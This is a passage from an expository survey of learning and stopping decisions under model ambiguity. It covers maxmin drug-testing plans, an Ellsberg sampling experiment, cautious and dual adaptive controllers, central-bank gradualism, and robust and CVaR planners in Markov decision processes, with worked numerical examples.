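The two values are equal when T is about 2.10. With more testing than that ahead, the plan does worse if the drug is useless, so the worst case is the lowest p in the range, and the firm mainly fears that the tests will be futile. With less testing ahead, the plan does worse if the drug works, because the firm may abandon the drug just before the breakthrough, so the worst case is the highest p.

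If the range is from 0.5 to 0.7, the best plan at the start is that of a Bayesian with a prior of 0.5, who stops after 2.20 years. By then the lowest probability has fallen to 0.1, but the highest is still 0.21. The highest is now the worst case, and under it the best plan is to keep testing. The table is for a naive firm, which makes a new plan at every moment.

| Years without a breakthrough | Range for p | Worst-case p | Further testing planned (years) |
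|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 to 0.59 | 0.48 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 0.27 to 0.46 | 0.46 | 2.04 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| 3.04 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The firm tests for 3.04 years, as long as a Bayesian with a prior of 0.7 and longer than a Bayesian with any other prior in the range. By the firm's own standard at the start, this is a small mistake, because testing for 3.04 years has a worst-case value of 77.6, compared with 79.0 for stopping as planned. The firm departs from its plan only because the worst case moves from one end of the range to the other. Dilation is not the cause, since a breakthrough would raise every probability to 1.

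A sophisticated firm foresees the overrun but tests for just as long. Because the range is so narrow, the firm does better to accept some excess testing than to adopt or abandon the drug too soon.

### Giving up early, at random

Foresight matters more when the range is wide. If the range runs from 0.1 to 0.9, a naive firm tests for 4.39 years. At the start, the worst case for this test is p = 0.1. A firm that believed p = 0.1 would much rather abandon the drug immediately, which it would value at 90. But if the firm abandoned the drug immediately, the worst case would be p = 0.9, at which abandoning is worth only 10.

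Auster and colleagues show that the sophisticated firm resolves this by randomising. At every moment it abandons the drug with a small probability, set so that the firm's prospects are equally good whether or not the drug works. In the example, the rate of abandonment starts at 0.29 per year and falls to 0.21 over the first 2.29 years. If no breakthrough comes, the firm has a 44 per cent probability of giving up during this time. If it has not given up by then, it stops randomising and tests for another 2.10 years. The firm might therefore abandon a promising drug after a few months, or test it for twice as long as a Bayesian with a prior of 0.5 would.

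The next table compares firms that share this range but differ in foresight and in the power to commit.

| Firm | Abandons the drug | Value if it works | Value if it does not | Worst case over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able to commit | after 2.10 years | 79.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Sophisticated | at random before 2.29 years, or after 4.39 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| Naive | after 4.39 years | 88.9 | 56.1 | 59.3 |

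Foresight recovers more than half of what the naive firm loses by being unable to commit. Naive and sophisticated firms differ most when their range runs from 0 to 1. Waiting never narrows that range, so a naive firm always plans 2.10 more years of testing and never stops if the drug is useless. A sophisticated firm gives up at a constant rate of 0.32 per year, which guarantees it 68.4. It tests a useless drug for 3.16 years on average and a working one for 0.76, so it spends longer on testing when drugs are less likely to work. A Bayesian with accurate priors would soon give up on drugs that are unlikely to work.

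Randomising protects the firm only if the worst case cannot depend on how the firm's own coin lands, and that assumption is debatable. Auster and colleagues prove that, with symmetrical payoffs like these, a firm that cannot randomise still stops early if its range is wide enough. It gives up at one isolated point, although it would go on testing just before or just after that point. But the range has to be extremely wide. In the example, even a range from 0.1 to 0.9 is too narrow, and the firm would test for the full 4.39 years.

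### Preferences that keep to the plan

Epstein and Ji (2019), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, object to describing a rational agent as someone who acts strategically against her future selves, and they see no reason to recommend a criterion that creates such conflicts. Their decision maker also follows the maxmin rule, but her set of priors is rectangular, so it contains every combination of worst cases she may face later. Her preferences are recursive, meaning that today's value of a plan is the worst-case expectation of tomorrow's value. The worst-case belief can still change with the evidence, but she has allowed for this from the start, so she never wants to revise her plan.

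In one application, the agent observes a continuous, noisy signal and must decide between two hypotheses, such as whether a drug has no effect or an effect of a known size. Epstein and Ji show that she uses two fixed boundaries, as a Bayesian would. She accepts the effect when the lowest probability in her range reaches the upper boundary, rejects it when the highest probability reaches the lower boundary, and never randomises.

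With symmetrical payoffs, her stopping boundaries are closer together than a Bayesian's. Suppose a Bayesian facing the same costs would stop at 0.1 or 0.9, and her probabilities range from 0.4 to 0.6 when the evidence is evenly balanced. By Epstein and Ji's formulas, she accepts the effect once her lowest probability reaches 0.885. She stops before 0.9 because the signal is less likely to be informative in her worst case, so further testing looks less useful. She still tests for longer than a Bayesian who started from 0.5, because the same evidence would put that Bayesian at 0.92, past the 0.9 boundary.

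The formulas for symmetrical payoffs imply that she need not wait until every Bayesian in her set would stop. They do not support Epstein and Ji's conclusion that she may stop even when all of them would continue. In the example, her highest probability is about 0.945 when she stops, so a Bayesian who held that probability would already have stopped, and the same is true for any other range.

Epstein and Ji's other application adds learning to Ellsberg's two urns. The decision maker knows that the second urn leans towards red or blue by a given amount, but not which way, and can pay to watch a noisy signal before betting on either urn. If her range of probabilities for a lean towards red is wide enough, she bets on the known urn without sampling. In their numerical example, a range of 0.48 to 0.52 hardly alters how much she samples, while a range of 0.475 to 0.525 stops her from sampling.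 If she does sample, she never bets on the known urn afterwards. She is certain that the second urn leans one way or the other, so an inconclusive signal returns her to where she started, when sampling seemed worthwhile.

### Which results come from the updating rule

A firm that can commit to a plan never has to act on updated beliefs, so its plan depends only on the maxmin rule and the set of priors. In the drug example, the firm follows the plan of a Bayesian whose prior is the one in the firm's range closest to 0.48. Ambiguity aversion by itself therefore raises the limit on testing time for unpromising drugs and lowers it for promising ones. With a range of 0.2 to 0.4, the firm tests for up to 1.79 years, compared with 1.35 for a Bayesian with a prior of 0.3. With a range of 0.5 to 0.7, it tests for up to 2.20 years, compared with 2.60 for a Bayesian with a prior of 0.6.

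The overrun from 2.20 to 3.04 years, on the other hand, comes from updating prior by prior without commitment. Under maximum-likelihood updating, the firm would discard every prior except the lowest after the first moment without a breakthrough, and would then stop after 2.20 years, as planned. But with the less promising drug, the same rule would lead the firm to stop after 0.81 years instead of the planned 1.79. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, the firm would keep to its plan for both drugs.

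Early random stopping requires still more of the firm, which must update prior by prior, be unable to commit to a plan, foresee that it would test for too long and benefit from randomising. The kind of evidence matters less. Auster and colleagues also analyse a continuous, noisy signal like Epstein and Ji's, and they again find excessive testing and, when the range is wide and testing is cheap, random early stopping. The two models therefore disagree mainly because they treat the set of priors differently.

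Keeping the set rectangular rules out a short list of scenarios, because a set of models closed under such combinations cannot be finite. Mazzon and Tankov (2024) point this out in *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning*, where they ask when the owner of a coal-fired power station should close it, if the owner can learn from carbon emissions which climate scenario is unfolding. They instead use the smooth criterion and have the owner commit to a plan at the outset.

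All the drug results also require that abandoning the drug be worth more if it is useless than if it works. That is plausible for a health service, which would regret withholding a good treatment. A company that earns nothing from an abandoned drug in either case fears only that the drug doesn't work. As Auster and colleagues note, a maxmin agent in that position behaves exactly like a Bayesian with the most pessimistic prior in its set. The company would therefore never test for too long by that prior's standard.

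### An experiment with two bags

Georgalos and Hey's *Learning under Ambiguity when Information Acquisition is Costly* (2019) tested Epstein and Ji's version of the Ellsberg problem on 114 people at the University of York. One bag held 50 red and 50 blue tokens. The other held 65 of one colour and 35 of the other, or 80 and 20 for some groups, and participants did not know which colour was more common. In each of 20 rounds, they could watch a noisy signal for up to a minute, at 2 or 4 pence a second depending on the group, and then bet on a colour from either bag to win 10 pounds.

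Participants bought information in 64 per cent of the rounds, whereas Georgalos and Hey would expect Bayesians to buy it almost every time. Fourteen people (12 per cent) rarely sampled and usually bet on the known bag when they hadn't sampled, as the model predicts for strong ambiguity aversion. However, after buying information, participants bet on the known bag 14 per cent of the time, which the model rules out. They did so about twice as often when the second bag only slightly favoured one outcome, so they may have treated a weak signal as a reason to play safe.

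Doubling the price should have shortened sampling. The average time fell from 17.8 to 14.5 seconds when the second bag leaned strongly, but it rose from 9.7 to 14.9 seconds when the bag leaned slightly.

Georgalos and Hey also estimated that Epstein and Ji's model better described 53 per cent of the 96 people who had sampled and then bet on the unknown bag at least once, and that a Bayesian model better described the other 47 per cent. This comparison leaves out every other explanation, including simple rules of thumb. The ambiguity may also have been slight, because a computer chose the direction of the lean at random in each round, and anyone who assumed the two directions were equally likely faced no ambiguity. In an abstract for the same experiment, Forster, Georgalos and Hey describe Epstein and Ji's predictions as in line with people's choices, which seems generous given the effect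 of price in the groups with a slight lean.

The experiment did not test for the overrun or the random stopping that Auster and colleagues predict. Evidence from related tasks is hard to interpret. *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity* (Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort, 2013) found that greater ambiguity made people wait longer before an irreversible decision, although its model predicts that ambiguity-averse people will wait less. *Learning to hesitate* (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2025) found that people gather too much information when they need little and too little when they need a lot. This resembles the pattern that ambiguity aversion produces in a firm that can commit, but the task involved known risks, so the pattern can evidently arise without ambiguity.

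## Cautious controllers and a central bank with two models

A firm that tests a drug can keep the tests separate from its final decision, but a machine that regulates a temperature or a chemical flow usually cannot, because it learns how strongly its actions work only by acting. Engineers call the regulated process the plant, and a controller that estimates the plant's unknown properties while steering it is an adaptive controller. One natural way of allowing for uncertainty can make such a controller almost stop acting, so that it also stops learning. This is called turn-off, and *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (Wittenmark, 1971) is an early study devoted to it.

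### How caution switches a controller off

Let y be the plant's distance from its target and u the controller's action. The next distance is

y′ = y + bu + e,

where e is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The controller does not know the gain b, which is the effect of one unit of action. Its beliefs about b follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance P, and it wants the next squared error to be small. It expects

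E[y′²] = (y + mu)² + Pu² + 1.

The middle term is the price of not knowing b, since a larger action spreads the possible results more widely. Setting the derivative, 2m(y + mu) + 2Pu, to zero gives the cautious law

u = −my/(m² + P).

A controller that treats its best estimate of b as the truth drops P and chooses u = −y/m. Engineers call this certainty equivalence.

After the controller sees y′, Bayes' rule reduces the variance of its beliefs to P/(1 + u²P). A larger action reduces the variance more because its effect is easier to distinguish from the noise. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, derive both formulas for a slightly more general plant.

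Suppose y = 1, m = 0.5 and P = 4, so even the sign of b is uncertain. The cautious action, about −0.12, lowers P only to 3.79, while the certainty-equivalent action, −2, lowers it to 0.24. But the cautious action is better for the next step, with an expected squared error of 1.94, against 2 for doing nothing and 17 for the certainty-equivalent action.

If b never changes, turn-off tends to end on its own in this plant. The noise accumulates and moves y away from the target, and the cautious action grows in proportion to y. At y = 10 the action is −1.18, which is large enough to cut P from 4 to 0.61. Turn-off is strictly permanent only when P is infinite or m is exactly zero, although Klenske and Hennig write that a turned-off system will never learn or act, even far from its target.

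A drifting gain is more serious. Suppose b changes a little at random in every step, which adds an amount D to P each time. Under the cautious law, one observation reduces P by

u²P²/(1 + u²P),

which is always less than m²y². With m = 0.5 and y = 1, the reduction is below 0.25 however large P is. If D is 0.3, P rises at every step for as long as m and y stay near these values, and the action shrinks as P rises. By the time P reaches 20, the action is only −0.025. If the plant tends to return towards its target unaided, y may never become large enough to wake the controller. Ritschel (2026), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture at the Technical University of Denmark, accordingly recommends the cautious controller for constant or nearly constant plants but not for plants that vary with time in general.

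### Caution without aversion to information

The cautious controller has a single prior and minimises an expected loss, so it is not averse to model uncertainty in the sense of the maxmin rule or the smooth criterion. It is cautious because its loss squares the errors, so any spread of results raises the expected loss. Although b is fixed, the controller chooses the same action as it would if it knew that nature drew a new b at random in every step, with mean m and variance P. There would then be nothing to learn about the next b.

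The cautious controller would not refuse free information. If someone told it the value of b, it could choose u = −y/b and expect a squared error of 1 instead of 1.94, so the information is worth 0.94 to it. But it looks only one step ahead, and what it learns from an action arrives too late to improve that action. It therefore ignores the later benefits of a test, whereas the maxmin agent at the slot machine counted them and still refused to test.

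A controller that looks even one step further ahead chooses differently. The table continues the example with y = 1, m = 0.5 and P = 4, and gives the expected squared error after one step and the total over two steps. In every row, the last action follows the cautious law, which is optimal for a final step.

| First action | u | P afterwards | Error after one step | Total over two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
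| None | 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.88 |
| Cautious | −0.12 | 3.79 | 1.94 | 4.79 |
| Best for two steps | −0.31 | 2.89 | 2.10 | 4.63 |
| Certainty-equivalent | −2 | 0.24 | 17.00 | about 19 |

The best two-step action is more than two and a half times the cautious one. It causes a slightly larger error now but reduces the next one by improving knowledge of b. It is still much smaller than the certainty-equivalent action, which reveals a great deal about b but causes far too large an error now.

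### Dual control

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term dual control for choosing actions by considering both their effect on the plant and their effect on what the controller will know. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, split the expected cost of an action into three parts: the cost if there were no uncertainty, a caution term, and a probing term. The caution term usually rises with the size of the action, as Pu² does above. The probing term falls because a larger action leaves less uncertainty for later decisions. The weight on that later uncertainty is approximately the value of future information.

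Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated seven two-period problems, running each controller 10,000 times. In one, a constant push of 3.5 per period drives the plant away from its target, and the controller's estimate of the gain is zero, with a variance of 0.5. The certainty-equivalent controller, the cautious one and two more elaborate adaptive rules all do nothing in the first period. They therefore learn nothing about the gain and do nothing in the second period either, for an average loss of 24.10. The best first action, 1.67, adds about 1 to the first-period loss but cuts the second-period loss by about 7.5, for an average total of 17.60.

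Probing could gain little in the other six problems, because the cautious controller came within half a per cent of the lowest possible cost in five of them and within 5 per cent in the sixth. Bar-Shalom and Tse's dual controller, which approximates the optimal one, had a higher cost than the cautious controller in all six. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute the cautious controller's success partly to the short horizon and partly to accidental learning, since an action meant only to correct an error also reveals something about the gain. Deliberate probing matters most when the controller would otherwise hardly act.

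Nobody can calculate the optimal dual controller for most plants. Even with two steps and one unknown gain, the second action depends in a complicated way on what the first one reveals, and Klenske and Hennig had to estimate the expected cost by sampling. Each further step or unknown quantity multiplies the work. *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986) computes the solution for a plant like the one above and reviews the numerical problems. Cervin (1998), in *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, approximated the solution for a gain that varies with time, and the resulting controller performed much better than both the cautious and the certainty-equivalent controllers.

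Most practical remedies therefore add something to the cautious controller. *Turn-off Reduction for the Cautious Regulator* (Sternby, 1978) simulated one simple scheme. Ritschel lists several others, such as setting a minimum size for the action, capping the uncertainty, or superimposing a small test signal. A minimum size doesn't prevent turn-off, but it keeps some information coming when turn-off occurs. All of these disturb a plant that the controller is supposed to keep steady, and the designer has to decide how much disturbance is worthwhile.

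Another remedy rewards the controller for reducing its uncertainty, as *Adaptive dual control* (2002) also recommends. If the reward is w times the ratio of the present variance to the next one, which is 1 + u²P, the law for the example becomes

u = −my/(m² + (1 − w)P).

Setting w = 0 gives the cautious law, and w = 1 gives certainty equivalence. A weight of about 0.66 reproduces the best two-step action. But above about 1.06, the reward outweighs the loss and the controller's preferred action becomes infinitely large. And if m is zero, the controller still does nothing at any weight below 1, although this is where it most needs to probe.

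### Worst-case controllers that experiment

Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, shows that a controller that guards against the worst case may have to probe. The controller knows how the system moves on its own but not how it responds to its single input, and may not even know the sign of that response. An adversary picks the response and the disturbances. Rantzer's controller guarantees that the expected total of squared deviations and squared actions is at most a fixed multiple of the total squared disturbance.

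For each possible response B, the controller adds up the squared disturbances needed to produce the data if B were true. The larger the sum, the worse B explains the data. When the data favour the current estimate clearly enough over its negative, −B, the controller acts as if the estimate were certain. Until then, it randomises its action, keeping the mean square at the same level but making the average smaller. If the data favour neither sign, the average is zero, and the controller can follow the rule by pushing at full strength in a direction chosen by a coin toss. A cautious controller with m = 0 would do nothing in the same position. Rantzer's earlier *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) finds the same switch from randomised exploration to certainty equivalence in another class of plants.

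The maxmin agent at the slot machine had a safe alternative that paid 0.5 a round. The controller of an unstable plant has no safe alternative, because the plant's deviation grows if the controller does nothing. A controller that plans for the worst case therefore has a reason to find out which way to push.

The value of probing also depends on what the controller doesn't know. In *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026), the controller knows how strongly a deviation carries over into the next step only to within Δ either way. Disturbances are at most 1, and the controller tries to minimize the largest deviation. The best guarantee is 1 + Δ. A controller that starts on target and probes with an action of size η can guarantee no better than 1 + (1 + η)Δ, provided this exceeds 1 + η. With Δ = 2, a probe of 0.5 raises the worst deviation from 3 to 4. Every optimal controller therefore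 stays passive until something moves the plant. This is compatible with Rantzer's result because any disturbance reveals how deviations carry over, but, as Rantzer points out, a controller can't learn the effect of its input without using it.

Other recent papers give reasons not to probe routinely. In a simulation in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026), a probing policy's regret, its accumulated shortfall against a benchmark, grows steadily, while regret under certainty equivalence stays bounded. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, let a simulated drone explore only when it could verify that exploring would be safe and would improve its mission.

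### Smaller moves for a central bank

Like an adaptive controller, a central bank must steer a system whose response it does not know, using interest rates or inflation to influence the economy. In 1967 William Brainard showed that a policymaker who is uncertain about a policy's effect should use less of it. Suppose a bank wants to lower inflation by 2 points, and expects each point on the interest rate to reduce inflation by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the bank ignored the uncertainty, it would raise the rate by 4 points. Brainard's rule multiplies this by m²/(m² + P), where m is the expected effect and P is its variance. The factor here is 0.8, so the bank raises the rate by 3.2 points. Economists call this cautious response attenuation or gradualism. In the control example, the factor was 1/17.

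A central bank that guards against a worst case instead of averaging will not necessarily act gradually. *Policymaking under uncertainty*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, finds that robust control, the engineering version of worst-case planning, also leads to gradualism in a variant of Brainard's model but can lead to aggressive policy in other models.

In the interest-rate example, how far the bank moves the rate depends on what it doubts. If it trusts the average effect of 0.5 but knows only an upper limit for the standard deviation, the worst case is that upper limit, and the bank moves the rate less than it would for any lower value. If it instead knows only that the effect lies between 0.25 and 0.75, a rise of 4 points leaves inflation at most 1 point off target in either direction, and any smaller rise could leave it further off. The bank therefore moves the rate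 exactly as far as if it were sure of 0.5. If the range runs from −0.25 to 1.25, any change in the rate might push inflation further from target, so the bank leaves the rate alone.

These decisions all cover a single period, so the bank gets no benefit from learning. A bank that will face the same economy next year has a reason to experiment.

### Can inflation buy lower unemployment?

Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, study a bank that is unsure which of two theories is right. One, which they associate with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, implies that a government can obtain lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. The other, associated with Robert Lucas, implies that only inflation people did not expect affects unemployment. Let U be unemployment, π inflation, and v the inflation that the bank plans one period ahead. Cogley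 and colleagues write the two models, apart from the random shocks, as

Samuelson–Solow: Uₜ = c₁ + A₁Uₜ₋₁ + B₁πₜ
Lucas: Uₜ = c₂ + A₂Uₜ₋₁ + B₂(πₜ − vₜ₋₁).

In both models, actual inflation equals planned inflation, v, plus a shock. The bank minimises the expected discounted sum of U² + λv², where U is unemployment. If it were sure of the Lucas model, it would plan no inflation, because planned inflation doesn't affect unemployment in that model. If it were sure of the Samuelson–Solow model, it would plan some inflation when unemployment was high.

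The bank gives the Samuelson–Solow model a probability α and updates α by Bayes' rule each period. Planned inflation is also an experiment, since it drives the two models' predictions apart. If the models had the same coefficients and the bank planned no inflation, they would predict the same unemployment, and the bank could not tell them apart however much data it had. A bank that came to favour the Lucas model too early could then stay with it for lack of evidence.

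Cogley and colleagues calibrated both models to US data through the early 1960s, before the high inflation of the 1970s. They solved the bank's problem twice, once for a bank that experiments and learns and once for a bank that learns but does not experiment. The difference between the two policies is due to experimentation.

That bank trusts its prior and both of its models. In *Robustness and U.S. Monetary Experimentation*, Cogley, Colacito and colleagues (2008) give the bank two separate fears: that each model may be wrong in some unspecified way, and that α may be wrong. They compute decision rules that guard against both and report that the two fears affect the rule differently.

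A one-period simplification, with invented numbers, shows how the fears can even work in opposite directions. Suppose that unemployment will be 2 points too high unless the bank does something. Each point of planned inflation lowers it by 0.5 if Samuelson and Solow are right and by nothing if Lucas is. The bank's loss is the square of the excess unemployment plus v²/8, and it considers the models equally likely. It then plans

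v = α/(α/4 + 1/8) = 2 points of inflation.

A bank that distrusts both models can imagine an opponent who adds h points to unemployment at a penalty of 2h². If excess unemployment would otherwise be g, the opponent's best choice is h = g, and the net loss is (2g)² − 2g² = 2g². This doubles the weight on unemployment under either model, so the bank plans more inflation. A bank that instead distrusts its prior might consider any α from 0.25 to 0.75. Its worst case is 0.25, because planned inflation does not lower unemployment in the Lucas model. This bank therefore plans less inflation.

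| Bank | Planned inflation | Difference between the models' predictions | Evidence, relative to the trusting bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts models and prior | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Distrusts the models | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| Distrusts the prior | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.4 |

The last column is the squared difference between the models' predictions, which determines how quickly the data favour the true model for a given level of noise. None of these banks experiments on purpose, so the evidence is a by-product of policy. A bank that looks many periods ahead, as in Cogley and colleagues' calculations, also considers the future value of the evidence, so the effects in this example need not have the same direction in their results.

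Evidence also affects the two fears differently. An opponent who can interfere with the models in every period remains a threat however long the bank watches, like the distrusted noise that caused a constant loss for Pourbabaee's decision maker. An opponent who can only choose the prior at the start loses influence as informative data accumulate. *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control* (2025) lets the opponent choose only the prior for a related reason, to avoid the excessive conservatism of more general robust controllers. This design still depends on actions that produce informative data, and in the one-period example the bank that distrusted its prior produced the least of it.

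## Planners that guard against the worst plausible environments

In most tasks given to learning machines, current decisions affect later situations, just as a central bank's decision this year affects the economy it will face next year. The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. For a delivery vehicle, for example, the states are junctions, the actions are roads, and each minute on the road reduces the reward.

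A planner that knows the transition probabilities can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. But planners usually have only estimates of these probabilities, which can have large errors even when they come from a lot of data. *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty* (Mannor, 2007) describes a women's clothing retailer with mailing and purchase records for 1.7 million customers. Estimates of a policy's value from 250 sub-samples, each with 657,000 observations, ranged from roughly 24 to 31 dollars, with a standard deviation of 2 dollars.

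### One policy for every model

A robust planner allows for such errors by using the maxmin rule to choose a policy over a set of models. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies sets that contain every model within a distance ρ of a central one. The distance is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If ρ is 0.1, a tenth of the probability can move from good next states to the worst one in the worst case.

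Robust planning is also a cautious approximation to the percentile criterion. If the set contains the true model with 95 per cent probability, the policy achieves at least its worst-case return over the set with at least that probability. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019) optimise a percentile directly, but they also look for a single stationary policy, which takes the same action whenever the agent is in a given state.

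Information has no value to a planner of this kind, because its policy cannot respond to what the agent learns about the model. In the slot machine example, the known machine pays 0.5 a round and the new one pays either 0.9 or 0.1. A fixed plan sets in advance how many of the ten rounds to spend on the new machine. Each of those rounds pays 0.4 more than the known machine if the new one is good and 0.4 less if it is bad. At even odds, every fixed plan has an expected total of 5, and a cautious planner picks the one that never uses the new machine. It cannot choose to try the new machine once and then keep the better of the two, which has an expected total of 6.8.

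Giving the robust planner a memory would not necessarily help. Lu and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, assume a rectangular set, in which the worst-case transition probabilities can be chosen separately for every state, action and step. This lets the planner work backwards, but it also means nothing the agent sees in one step limits what may happen in the next. A new machine that paid 0.9 in the first round could still pay 0.1 in the second, so even an agent with a perfect memory would have no reason to test it.

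### A planner that can respond

A Bayes-adaptive planner includes the agent's beliefs, or the whole history that produced them, in the state. Its plan can therefore specify different actions after different observations, and it can weigh the downsides of a test against the benefit of using the result later. This takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes scaling as a major issue and reports only a few successful applications, in advertising and robotics.

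How much such a planner explores depends on its criterion. Take the new slot machine again, which a maxmin agent refused to try over ten rounds, and apply CVaR over models with p = 0.5. Over T rounds, trying the machine gains 0.4T if it is good and loses 0.4 if it is bad. CVaR at level α can raise the weight of the bad model from 0.5 to 0.5/α, or to 1 if α is 0.5 or less. Trying is worthwhile when

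(1 − 0.5/α) × 0.4T ≥ (0.5/α) × 0.4, that is, when α ≥ 0.5 + 0.5/T.

With ten rounds, the agent tries the machine only if α is at least 0.55. With α = 0.52 it needs 25 rounds. With α = 0.5 or less it never tries the machine, because the worst fraction α of its models then includes only the one in which trying loses 0.4.

A maxmin agent will explore if its lowest p is above zero and the horizon is long enough. For a CVaR agent, the lowest p is 1 − 0.5/α, which is above zero only if α exceeds the probability the agent gives to the bad machine. This makes the lowest p easier to justify than one a designer has simply chosen. If the agent came to believe the machine was good with probability 0.9, an α of 0.2 would be enough to make it explore, because the lowest p would then be 0.5.

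Decisions change more abruptly under the percentile criterion. Suppose an agent scores the trial by the return it can reach with 80 per cent probability. At even odds that the machine is good, the score is 4.6 and the agent refuses the trial. If the machine is good with probability 0.85, the score is 9 and the agent accepts. It would still accept if a bad machine lost it a thousand on the first pull, because the worst 20 per cent of models don't affect the score.

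### Tests that gamble and tests that insure

Greater aversion made the agent less willing to test the slot machine because it already had a safe option. The effect can reverse when every available action is risky. Suppose a vehicle must cross a river by one of two bridges. There is a 0.9 probability that both are sound, a 0.05 probability that only the left one is unsound, and a 0.05 probability that only the right one is unsound. Crossing a sound bridge is worth 10 and crossing an unsound one is worth −10. The vehicle can first make a detour that lowers its payoff by 2 and shows for certain which bridge, if either, is unsound.

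With the detour, the vehicle gets 8 in every model. Without it, the expected result is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, so an expected utility maximiser crosses straight away. CVaR can raise the weight of the model in which the chosen bridge is unsound to 0.05/α, so for any α of at least 0.05 the score without the detour is

10 − 20 × 0.05/α = 10 − 1/α.

Knowing the condition of the bridges guarantees a payoff of 10 before the deduction for the detour, so the value of this information is 1/α. This value rises from 1 for an expected utility maximiser to 10 for an agent with α = 0.1. The table compares this test with ten rounds at the slot machines.

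| α | Trying the new machine (staying with the known one scores 5) | Choice | Crossing without the detour (making it scores 8) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.80 | tries | 9.00 | crosses |
| 0.6 | 5.33 | tries | 8.33 | crosses |
| 0.4 | 4.60 | refuses | 7.50 | inspects |
| 0.2 | 4.60 | refuses | 5.00 | inspects |
| 0.1 | 4.60 | refuses | 0.00 | inspects |

The same increase in caution that stops an agent from trying the slot machine leads it to inspect the bridges. Trying the machine gives up a sure payoff for one that depends on the model, while inspecting the bridges replaces a result that depends on the model with a sure one. Predicting what a more cautious agent will do therefore requires comparing how it fares in its worst models with and without the test.

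An agent with α below 0.1 could reduce its exposure by tossing a coin to choose between the bridges, because CVaR over models averages over chance within each model. With the coin, the expected result is at least 0 in every model, so the information is worth at most 10. Without the coin, the information would be worth 20 at α = 0.05.

A robust planner with a rectangular set would not even take the detour to inspect the bridges. The set lets every state and action vary separately, and some model allows each bridge to collapse, so the set includes a case in which the inspection clears a bridge that then collapses. In the worst case, the detour scores −10 − 2 = −12 and crossing at once scores −10, so the planner crosses at once.

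### Paying to improve a percentile

In *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (2007), Delage and Mannor use the percentile criterion as a compromise between optimism and pessimism about the model. They also propose an exploration strategy for a planner that can spend money, time or computation to reduce its uncertainty.

Finding the best policy under this criterion is hard. Mannor reports that the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, even when the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain. It becomes tractable if beliefs about the rewards follow a normal distribution, because the planner can then maximise

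expected return − k × (standard deviation of the return across models),

where k depends on the confidence level and is about 2.33 for 99 per cent. For uncertain transitions, Delage and Mannor have an approximation that improves as the planner collects more data on each action. In 2007 it was practical for about 1,000 states.

Mannor's test problem is a machine that passes through 50 stages of wear. In the last stage, running it costs 100 on average, with a variance of 800 across models (a standard deviation of about 28.3). A repair costs about 130, with much less uncertainty. A planner that ignores model uncertainty keeps running the machine. A cautious planner repairs it because, at 99 per cent confidence, the cost of running it for one period is 100 + 2.33 × 28.3, or about 166.

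In the same example, a percentile planner should pay nothing to learn the true average running cost, C, before deciding. Suppose the repair cost is exactly 130. A neutral manager would run the machine without the information, so learning C helps only if it is above 130, and is worth 2.1 on average. The cautious manager can plan to run the machine if C is below 130 and repair it otherwise. This plan has a 14 per cent probability of costing 130, so at 99 per cent confidence it scores 130, the same as always repairing. The information is worth nothing to a percentile planner at any other confidence level either, because capping a cost at 130 caps each of its percentiles at 130.

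The result is very different if the manager takes the percentile after learning C. No doubt then remains, so the score is the smaller of C and 130. It averages 97.9, which is 32.1 better than the 130 the cautious manager would have paid without the information. A designer who chooses tests by how much they improve the percentile score on average would therefore spend up to 32.1 on a test that the same criterion values at zero when applied to the whole plan.

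There is a case for spending the money, because this manager would otherwise have paid for the repair, so the saving is real on average. Such a planner is cautious when it acts but averages over its beliefs when it decides whether to learn, so it again has a reason to explore. A test should count only to the extent that it can change a decision, but this measure can also reward useless tests. If running the machine were the only option, learning C would improve the score from 166 to an average of 100 without changing what the manager does.

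### Planners and trained agents in experiments

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use a form of smooth ambiguity aversion. They compute the expected return R(m) of a policy under each model m and score the policy by

(1/β) × log Σₘ b(m) exp(βR(m)).

The agent is averse to model uncertainty when β is negative and seeks it out when β is positive. For ten rounds at the slot machines with p = 0.5, this criterion favours trying the new machine unless β is below about −1.73. Adding more rounds barely lowers this threshold, and an agent with β = −1.74 would refuse to try the new machine however long the horizon.

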